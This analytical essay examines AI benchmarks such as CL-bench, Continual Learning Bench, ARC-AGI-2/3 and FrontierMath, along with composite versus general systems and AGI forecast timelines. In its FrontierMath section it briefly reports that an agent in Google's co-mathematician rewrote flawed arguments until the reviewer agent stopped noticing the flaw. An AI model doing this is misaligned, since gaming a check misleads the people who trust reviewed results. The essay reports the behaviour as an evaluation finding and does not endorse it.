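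As with errors in a long task, though, real failures are not independent. Misreading one clause can make a model fail several rubrics at once, and some contexts are much harder than others. The number of rubrics also varies between tasks, from 4 in the drone example to a maximum of 114. At 92% per rubric, a model would solve 72% of tasks with 4 rubrics but under 4% of tasks with 40. Tasks with few rubrics raise the average, so a model could solve 23.7% of tasks overall with a success rate below 92% per rubric.

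Results from May 2026 show how strongly failures cluster. Wizwand's *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)*, a results table on an aggregator's site, gives both measures for six systems built on the small model GPT-5-mini. The best system solved 26% of tasks and met 63.4% of rubrics. If failures were independent and each task had 17 rubrics, a system with that rubric score would meet all 17 on only about 0.04% of tasks. The table is a third party's copy and may cover only some of the tasks, but neither problem could explain a gap that large.

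The headline score is therefore weak evidence of how much of the material GPT-5.1 learned. With 17 rubrics per task, a model that solves 23.7% of tasks could have met anywhere from 24% of all rubrics, if its failed answers met none, to 96%, if each failed answer missed only one. The 92% estimate is near the top of this range, but the GPT-5-mini results suggest that the true figure is well below 92%. The score is better evidence about reliability, because it shows that in early 2026 the best model tested seldom completed a whole task correctly from unfamiliar instructions.

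Whether one missed requirement should fail the whole task depends on the requirement. The drone plan is unusable without airspace clearance, but a formatting error takes a minute to fix. The strict rule also magnifies mistakes by the judge, which was GPT-5.1 itself. Human annotators checked 100 of its assessments and found more than 90% accurate, and two other models agreed with it more than 90% of the time. But even a judge that wrongly failed only 1 in 100 satisfied rubrics would reject about 16% of perfect answers on tasks with 17 rubrics.

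### Messy everyday records

Most people's information is less orderly than a manual. *CL-bench Life*, published by the same group in April 2026, has 405 tasks based on group chats, personal notes, edit histories, activity logs and similar records. In one, a book club plans a dinner over a long chat. The date and venue change several times, members mention constraints in passing, and the model has to work out what they finally decided, who is coming and who organised it. In another, the model is given a cyclist's old trip plans, ride logs and maintenance notes, and has to write a checklist for the next long ride based on what went wrong before.

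GPT-5.4 had the highest solve rate, 19.3%, and the ten models averaged 13.8%. In group chats, models often mixed up the participants or misunderstood what someone was referring to. The length of the material was not strongly related to the solve rate, so a larger context window would probably not help much. The two benchmarks used different tasks and models, so the lower scores do not by themselves show that everyday records are harder than technical documents.

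*CL-bench Life* comes closer than CL-bench to testing whether a system can identify what matters, because nobody has marked the relevant messages. But the user's question still helps the model find them. A closer test would give the model the chat and an ordinary request, such as booking a table for the club, and check whether it took into account that one member can't eat shellfish.

### Keeping what has been learned

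Each of these tasks ends once the model has answered. To test retention, researchers have to give a system a series of related tasks and check whether the early ones help with the later ones. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) does this with six sequences of tasks, with 301 instances in total. The sequences cover fixing software, monitoring radio signals, studying patient survival, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. Each has a hidden structure that a system can discover only through experience, such as the habits of the poker opponent.

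In the database sequence, a system answers 40 questions about a collection of product reviews whose tables and columns have obscure names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it doesn't use. A system that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so the system also has to recognise that some of what it knows is out of date.

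A high reward could simply mean that the model was good at databases to begin with. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its experience and once with a fresh start on every instance, and calculate:

normalised gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

If a system saves 20% of its queries when it starts fresh and 50% with experience, its gain is 0.30/0.80, or 37.5% of the possible improvement.

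The simplest way to let a model use its earlier experience is to leave the whole history in the context window. The researchers compared this with three kinds of added memory. A notepad lets the model keep notes that it sees at every later step. Mem0 automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after each instance. The table shows the normalised gain for the three models they tested both with the full history and with added memory.

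| Model | Whole history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | not tested | not tested |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. This broadly holds for overall rewards, but the gains are more mixed. Mem0 equalled plain history with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better than plain history with Gemini. On the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, where the figures differ slightly from the paper's, Mem0 is ahead of plain history with GPT-5.4, at 22.4% to 18.9%. Most of these estimates have margins of error of 3 to 9 points. The evidence against ACE is clearer, since a full run cost $62.80, more than three times as much as plain history with the same model, for less than half the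 gain.

Systems often formed a wrong belief early, saved it, and kept using it after feedback had shown that it was wrong. At least with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the notepad gave the best results on the first instance after conditions changed. But systems with the full history adapted faster once they had some feedback on the new conditions.

The best system captured only about a quarter of the available improvement. It clearly learned in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, but hardly at all in poker, software or patient survival. No system found the pattern in the survival studies, although experts had judged it learnable. Snorkel AI and its partners are still working on human scores for some of the tasks, so nobody knows yet how much of the gap a person would close.

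The success of plain history is also weaker evidence of memory than it looks. The longest sequence has 120 instances, but a year of office work would produce far more text than any context window could hold. Keeping the whole history in that window is the kind of masking that Reynolds warned about. The researchers did not test methods that change a model's weights. The newest of the 12 systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer at the frontier.

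### Working out what an unfamiliar situation requires

ARC-AGI-3 tests systems on simple, turn-based two-dimensional games without giving them any instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

A player's score depends on efficiency as well as finishing. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC Prize squares the ratio of human actions to the system's actions, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit. A score of 60% therefore does not mean the system solved 60% of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only about 48% on the public games.

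Every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had set a record of 7.8%, and later that month Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another for the same model.

The two harnesses differ in what information the model receives before each move. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model writes notes and chooses which ones to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations by replacing older material with a summary.

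Astra's scores varied with the amount of reasoning it was set to do:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different settings, so the fairest comparison is at maximum effort, where the adapter raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost from about $26,000 to $17,000. In the same harness and setting, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

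OpenAI had already described the likely cause in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a post about GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness of the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced one-sixth as much output.

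Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 leave some doubt about how unfamiliar the games were to the models. Opus 5 and Astra both came out after the format was public, so their developers could have trained them on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did worse than the older model on one game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results come from one researcher's benchmark, but they fit the idea that some of the progress on ARC-AGI-3 came from practice at this kind of game.

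ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and notes that the games are closed and deterministic, unlike most of the real world. A player also knows that there is a puzzle to solve, while an assistant that receives the manager's own expense claim gets no such warning.

### Is the ability built in or added on?

Much of the ability behind Astra's two scores may belong to the system around the model, since the weights were the same and only the harness changed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where the model itself has to decide what to remember, and Astra fell well short of that.

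Later scores seem to support this reading. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 completed every level in the developers' harness, compared with its official score of 30.16%. This claim needs caution. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* explains that outside results on ARC-AGI-3 are self-reported and come from the public games, which developers can study in advance. A harness can contain a lot of its designers' knowledge. With one hand-made harness, a model scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

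The other reading is that the model has the ability but a poor harness keeps the model from using it. OpenAI's adapter contains no knowledge of the games and mainly gives the model back its own earlier work. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes a similar distinction. He rejects harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided that companies report the settings and the cost.

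The comparison between OpenAI's two models is good evidence for this second reading. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, while Astra reached at least 96.7% at every level of effort with the same kind of help. The two results come from different sets of games, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. If the harness accounted for most of the performance, replacing the model would not change the score so much.

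The evidence suggests that working out the rules of an unfamiliar game depends mainly on the model, while continuing to use them over hundreds of moves depends heavily on what the harness preserves. Continual Learning Bench also supports this, although its results seem at first to show that added memory helps little. The Standard harness is much like the notepad, since both require the model to choose in advance what to write down. In most of the comparisons, systems did better when they kept more of their own experience.

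Even this division is imprecise, because OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarised, so Astra learned to work with the features that the adapter supplies. Removing them tests the model under conditions it was not trained for. It may be reasonable to expect an AGI to handle that, but it makes the Standard score a poor measure of what the model can do in ordinary use.

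None of this is evidence that specialised tools add up to a general system, because neither ARC Prize harness contains any specialised tools. In a more relevant trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and the model built its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting patrols, and checked their predictions against what it saw. This resembles the process Drexler described, in which a system develops a specialist when it meets a gap in its abilities. But here a general model had to understand the game before it could build the specialists, and it made a new set for every game instead of adding to a lasting collection.

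## What has happened in practice to specialised and composite systems

The experiments on tools and teams compared arrangements at one moment, usually with the same models on both sides. In practice, developers release better models every few months, so a composite system also has to compete with general models that did not exist when its designers started work. Four fields have a public record of that competition: mathematics olympiads, programming contests, research mathematics and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each, a more general system overtook a specialised or composite one within about a year.

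### Mathematics olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, two specialised systems together solved four of the problems. Their 28 points would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

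At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A language model suggests steps, and AlphaZero, a learning method that had earlier learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play, reinforces those that lead to a verified proof. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a program that makes geometric deductions, and it solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. People had to translate every problem into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.

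A year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of Google's general model Gemini had solved five of the six problems. The olympiad's coordinators graded its answers and awarded 35 points, enough for gold. Gemini read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. The problems differed from the previous year's, so the seven extra points are only a rough measure of progress, but working without translators and finishing in hours was a clear advance.

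The two approaches overlapped, however. Google DeepMind had tried a Gemini-based natural-language system on the 2024 problems and found the results promising. It also kept developing AlphaProof after Gemini's gold. AlphaProof could remain useful as a checker even where it is no longer the best solver, because a program can check a proof in Lean, while a prose proof usually needs a person to check it.

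### Programming contests

OpenAI made a closer comparison by trying a specialised system and a general model on the same problems. Its paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. OpenAI gave o1 more training on programming and added a procedure designed by hand:

1. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem.
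2. It also helped to produce 256 test inputs, and the system grouped together programs that gave the same outputs on all of them.
3. A formula ranked the groups, using a learned estimate of quality and penalties for failed tests.
4. The system submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, beginning with the hardest parts.

The result was 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Fifty random submissions would have scored 156, so the selection procedure added nearly 60 points. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a general model, without this procedure. It scored 395.64, above the gold threshold of about 360. The contest took place after o3's training data ended, and OpenAI searched that data for the problems, so memorised answers probably don't explain its score.

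Ratings on Codeforces, a contest website, separate the effects of the extra training and the procedure.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full procedure | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialisation added 541 points to o1's rating, 407 of which came from the hand-designed procedure. An early version of o3 rated another 510 points higher without that procedure. During training, o3 had learned a method that served some of the same purposes. When a solution was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple and compared the two programs' outputs. This fits Sutton's argument well, since training produced a strategy that engineers had previously designed by hand.

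The best general model overtook o1-ioi, but hand-built procedures and specialised training are still useful to developers who work with weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) generated, clustered and ranked programs much as o1-ioi did, and brought a model that anyone can download to gold-medal level on the 2025 contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines specialised training with a loop that repeatedly revises programs.

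### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, was partly a response to the olympiad silver medal. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who helped to write the hardest problems, reports that AI solved 2% of the problems at launch in December 2024. The organisers expected scores to stay below 5% for years, but scores reached 10 to 25% within months. Epoch AI then added Tier 4, whose 50 problems resemble short research projects.

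In May 2026, Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues reported in *AI co-mathematician* that a composite system from Google had solved 23 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that were not public samples, or 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind many of the system's agents, had scored 19%. A project coordinator divides the work into several lines of research, each with its own coordinator. These coordinators can call on agents that search the literature, write code or attempt proofs, and other agents review the drafts.

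These agents are specialists only in a limited sense, since they are standard Gemini models with different roles and tools. The system does not include AlphaProof. But the tools did seem to matter. On a tiling problem from a separate internal test, the composite turned the core of the question into a logic puzzle and solved it with an existing software library, while the single models attempted a much harder theoretical solution. On another problem, the composite found the exact statements of the theorems it needed in published papers.

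Extra computation probably also explains part of the gain. The composite could work on each FrontierMath problem for up to 48 hours with no limit on tokens, whereas Epoch AI's usual tests give a model a Python interpreter and cap its tokens. Reviewing also sometimes failed because an agent that could not repair a flawed argument rewrote it until the reviewer no longer noticed the flaw. Zheng and colleagues describe this as relatively rare, but such shared blind spots make checks and retries less effective than a simple calculation suggests.

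In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. This score is not directly comparable with that of Google's composite, because in June Epoch AI had addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A faulty answer key can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, so Google's composite might have scored higher on the corrected set. Vellum, a software vendor, notes that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. That access is unlikely to explain the whole advance, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%.

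### ARC-AGI-2

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, the independent researcher Land (2026) collected up to 29 attempts at each puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts used text, some used a picture, and others involved writing a program. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and each chose the two most promising answers.

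Land did not use a majority vote because, on the hardest puzzles, most attempts tended to make the same mistake. On the public puzzles, the judges got seven more test grids right than a vote would have. Three copies of GPT-5.2 also judged better than a mixed panel of all three companies' models, although the mixture was useful for producing candidates.

ARC Prize announced the official result of 72.9%, at $38.99 per puzzle, on 3 February 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro was next with 54.2%. The third entry, at 54.0%, was Gemini 3 Pro inside a refinement loop built by the company Poetiq, although Land describes it, like GPT-5.2 Pro, as a standalone model. According to ARC Prize (2025), the loop had raised Gemini's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle.

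Within days, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced a verified score of 84.6%. Land had submitted his system in mid-December, so counting from then, his lead lasted about two months. One of the companies whose models he used had also nearly closed the gap. Its Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% by itself, up from 37.6% for Opus 4.5, according to a table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*.

General models had already overtaken composite systems on this benchmark. Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang had built systems that generate, test and revise possible rules for each puzzle. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, records that Gemini 3 Pro and an early Deep Think scored far higher than both. Composites kept regaining the lead, but only by building on newer general models. Poetiq then built its loop around Gemini 3 Pro, and Land combined Gemini 3 with models from two other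 companies.

### How general were the successors?

None of the four successors was simply a general model giving one unaided answer.

| Successor | Help while solving | Preparation or possible advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 olympiad | Explored several solutions in parallel | Extra training on problem solving and proofs, a collection of good solutions, and advice on olympiad problems |
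| o3, 2024 informatics problems | Ran and tested its own code; OpenAI chose 50 of 1,024 attempts per problem | More reinforcement learning, but no hand-built contest procedure |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Tier 4 | Probably a Python interpreter, as in Epoch AI's usual tests | OpenAI's access to part of the benchmark |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC-AGI-2 | Explored several hypotheses in parallel | Possible familiarity with this type of puzzle |

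Deep Think has the most in common with the composite systems it overtook. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, attributes its performance to exploring several hypotheses at once, and the December version ran code to reach 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2. Google calls Deep Think a "specialized reasoning mode". Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* explains that customers received a variation of the olympiad-winning model, with code execution and web search built into the app.

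ARC Prize predicted in 2025 that general refinement methods would move "behind the API". A customer would then send one request and receive one answer, without seeing how many attempts, tools or models had contributed. Deep Think broadly fits that prediction, although there is no evidence that Google took its method from Land or Poetiq. In such cases the system is still a composite, but the model's developer now coordinates the parts, and people outside the company can no longer easily tell it from a unified system.

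The successors were still more general. The updated Deep Think also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 mathematics olympiad, a Codeforces rating of 3455 and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, whereas Land's published procedure is for grid puzzles and AlphaProof is for mathematics. But part of Deep Think's advantage on ARC-AGI-2 may come from familiarity with the puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' standard colours, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that Gemini had seen a lot of ARC data in training.

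There is less evidence that the earlier systems helped to produce the later ones. OpenAI says its work on o3 built on insights from o1-ioi, which is a direct link, but the contribution of such insights is hard to measure. Luong and Lockhart mention training Gemini on theorem-proving data but do not say whether any of it came from AlphaProof. If any did, that would be a clear example of a specialised system supplying training data that a general one needed.

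### Specialists that have kept their place

Specialised systems have lasted longer in several other fields, where language models have not replaced them. Chess engines have been able to beat the best human players since the late 1990s, and players still use engines such as Stockfish for serious analysis. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Weather models such as GraphCast (2023) learn from decades of records to predict how the atmosphere will change.

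The inputs to these tasks are positions, sequences or measurements instead of prose, each field has plenty of data or an easy way to generate it, and results are fairly easy to score. General models and specialists can coexist because a company gains little by training a language model to predict tomorrow's air pressure when it can call a weather model and explain the forecast.

These specialised systems also do not contradict Sutton, who objected to building human knowledge into a system by hand. A general learning method can produce systems that are each narrow. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with one general method, which AlphaProof later applied to proofs.

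### Forecasting with several firms' models

Composite systems also led a recent forecasting contest. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Entrants in this seasonal competition forecast things such as the future price of oil. Hindustan Times reports that other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. Some of the best forecasting systems combine language models from different firms, and these models investigate parts of a question and then debate the answer. Mantic, a British startup, also gives its system paywalled data.

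Forecasters call the harness that organises this work a scaffold. In a trial described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system from the company FutureSearch estimated the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It started three subagents and read 16 websites within two minutes. After five minutes it answered 7%, citing 212 sources, and the run cost $8. A rival system from Preseen answered 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster said 5 to 10%. The three forecasts roughly agree, but nobody can check their accuracy until 2040.

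Metaculus has estimated that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. On that estimate, a general model released nine months from now would forecast as well without a scaffold as today's best model does with one. The estimate was about nine months old by the summer of 2026, and several people in the field thought it was too low. Expressing the advantage in months is still useful because it suggests that forecasting could follow the same course as ARC-AGI-2.

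The Cup is also weak evidence that elaborate scaffolds are necessary. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot, which beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Luck also plays a large part. Preseen's AI came third in the spring, but one of its systems was 40th partway through the summer contest. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. It says AI forecasters are close to human performance but can still be overconfident or miss connections that a person would make.

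### Why the cases are hard to generalise from

These cases are known because someone announced a score. A company that builds a composite system and gains nothing from it has little reason to report that, and few people write about a general model that fails to replace a weather model. The four cases in which a general system took over are therefore not a random sample, and comparing their number with the number of exceptions would not show how often general systems take over.

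They also come from tasks whose answers people or programs can check. ARC Prize argued in 2025 that AI could reliably automate a task if the underlying model knew enough about the field and the task provided verifiable feedback. A programming contest meets both conditions, but processing expense claims may not provide verifiable feedback.

The result also depends on the date. ARC-AGI-2 counted as a success for composite systems on 3 February 2026, but for a general model's reasoning mode later that month. In a year, forecasting might also count as a success for general models, or new scaffolds might still lead.

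Most importantly, we cannot tell whether AlphaProof hastened Gemini's gold medal, because nobody saw how Gemini would have developed if Google DeepMind had never built AlphaProof. Rerunning an old composite with newer models would show only whether its design still helps. Land expects his method to score higher with stronger models but to add less to the best of them. FrontierMath Tier 4 can hardly test that any more, because a composite built on Astra could gain at most 2.4 percentage points.

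### Joined tools in ordinary use

Contest results are also weak evidence about whether combined tools help an ordinary firm. MCP and A2A are widely used, but the number of available MCP servers, or of companies that support A2A, is a poor measure of useful work. A server is counted even if no agent ever completes a job with it.

A survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reported in August 2026, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. This suggests that a large increase in the use of agents has not yet brought many more firms a profit they can identify. The 37% figure does not measure the size of the effect, so it would not show whether firms that already benefited had begun to benefit more.

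Agents are likely to need human help with long tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that when it used agents for its own research, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. If agents completed 80% of such tasks with help available, for example, they would have completed fewer than 40% with no intervention. Some interventions may have been as small as approving a request, while others may have supplied context that the agent lacked, and the overall percentage doesn't distinguish between them.

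### Why the benefits may be delayed

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the economics of adoption, as well as technical progress, will determine when a patchwork AGI could appear. They cite the "Productivity J-Curve", an idea that economists have applied to electricity and information technology. A new technology often requires a firm to reorganise its work, retrain staff and build supporting systems. The firm pays for this immediately, but most of the benefit comes later, so measured productivity can fall before it rises.

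Suppose ten people process a company's expense claims, and two of them spend a year redesigning the work around agents. They write down unwritten rules, decide what an agent may approve and correct old records. The department processes 20% fewer claims that year for the same wages. If the new system then lets the ten people process 30% more claims than before the redesign, they make up the lost work eight months into the second year. In a survey taken during the first year, the company would report that it was scaling agents and making less money.

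This could explain McKinsey's figures, but so could agents that don't help much. The J-curve argument is also hard to disprove if nobody says when the gains should arrive, since any disappointing result can then count as part of the dip. A better test would follow firms that reorganised at different times. If the argument is right, firms that reorganised earlier should show gains first, and firms that bought agents without changing how they work should gain less.

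Tomašev and colleagues think the network of agents could grow very quickly if common standards made agents much easier to connect. Standards reduce only some of the work, though. With a protocol, a firm can connect an agent to its expense system in an afternoon, but it still has to decide which claims the agent may approve and who should review the manager's own claims.

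## Forecasts from expert surveys and forecasting platforms

Several organisations ask people to forecast when a general AI system will arrive. The median answers to their latest questions range from September 2027 to 2098. Much of that range comes from differences between the questions in what a system must be able to do and whether a set of specialised tools would count.

The earliest dates come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast events and earn points for accuracy. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI venues. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports the results of AI Impacts' newest survey. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. It published both groups'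 dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Question | What has to exist | Who answered, and when | Median | Spread | Would a composite count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One unified system that passes four tests | About 1,800 forecasters, October 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | Not if it is a set of specialists |
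| Metaculus, first general AI | One unified system that passes harder tests | About 1,900 forecasters, October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | Not if it is a set of specialists |
| AI Impacts, every task | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 1,580 researchers for the whole survey, December 2024 | 2042 | In 2023: 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Yes |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Machines better and cheaper than people in every occupation | Same survey | 2098 | In 2023: 10% chance by 2037, 50% by 2116 | Yes |
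| Forecasting Research Institute | A commercial system better than leading professionals at non-physical work | Expert panel, April to May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | 2039 to 2065 | Probably, if sold as one system |

For Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, the spread is the range from the date with a 25% chance to the date with a 75% chance. The institute's superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

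### The unified-system clause

Metaculus opened its question about weakly general AI in January 2020. An early version, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, asked for a single unified software system that could do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize
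- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where common sense determines what a word such as "it" refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

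Metaculus used "unified" to mean integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress during the game. The requirement is meant to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks" like these four. It would rule out Drexler's collection of services, at least if no general model coordinated them, but a general model that calls a few tools would probably qualify.

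The examples in the clause are easier to satisfy than its purpose suggests. A developer could connect a game-playing program to a language model that reads the program's records and reports on its progress. The combined system could describe what it was doing and still be two specialised systems joined together. If the outcome were disputed, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses would decide by majority vote, so forecasters also have to guess how strictly the three would read the clause.

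Metaculus's question about the first general AI system also requires a unified system but sets harder tests, including holding a two-hour conversation with judges who try to identify the machine, and assembling a model car from written instructions. The car test requires robotics, which most definitions of AGI leave out.

### Why the Metaculus dates moved

Saved copies of the two questions, some of them held by Longterm Wiki, show how the medians changed.

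| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, even though models improved a great deal. Forecasters had not necessarily become more pessimistic. In August 2025 they gave a 25% chance to dates before 9 January 2026, and when those dates passed without a qualifying system, that probability had to move to later ones. Interpolating linearly between the August quartiles and removing the probability before late July 2026 gives a median in mid-2029, almost a year later than the actual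 July median. This rough calculation suggests that the passage of time alone could account for the whole delay.

The passage of time explains less of the change in the other question. Starting from the February 2025 quartiles, the same calculation gives a median of about early 2032 for October 2025, but the actual median was June 2033. Forecasters seem to have become more cautious that year. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, a forum post, tracks individual forecasters, since an aggregate can move merely because different people are forecasting. Three researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026.

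The criteria may also have pushed the weakly general date later, because developers have little reason to test them. A credible statement from a developer would be enough to settle the question, but a company gains little by showing that its newest model can explore Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984. A model that solves research mathematics should find the SAT easy, but a company that trains on much of the public web has probably included far more than the nine SAT exams the criterion allows, and few companies would train a separate model to comply. On the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the unified-system requirement.

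The median is therefore partly a forecast of whether anyone will try. It moved about a year earlier between July and October 2026, and the median for the first general system moved about two years earlier. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, another test of learning games, came out in the same period and may have contributed to these shifts. But much else happened in those months, and the medians don't show why forecasters changed their estimates.

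In the October copy, the lower quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, which has already passed. A forecast can include past dates because Metaculus dates success from the first public description of a system's abilities, even if people only later agree that it met the criteria. Some forecasters may think a qualifying system already exists.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition refers to "machines" in the plural and doesn't require one system to do everything. A large enough collection of specialised machines, such as translators, robot plumbers and programs that check expense claims, would qualify. As in Drexler's model, some of them would have to coordinate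 the others and learn new work.

In the survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, researchers estimated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. The corresponding date was 2047 in the 2023 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2061 in 2016. The 2024 responses predate GPT-5 and almost all the systems in the experiments on tools and teams.

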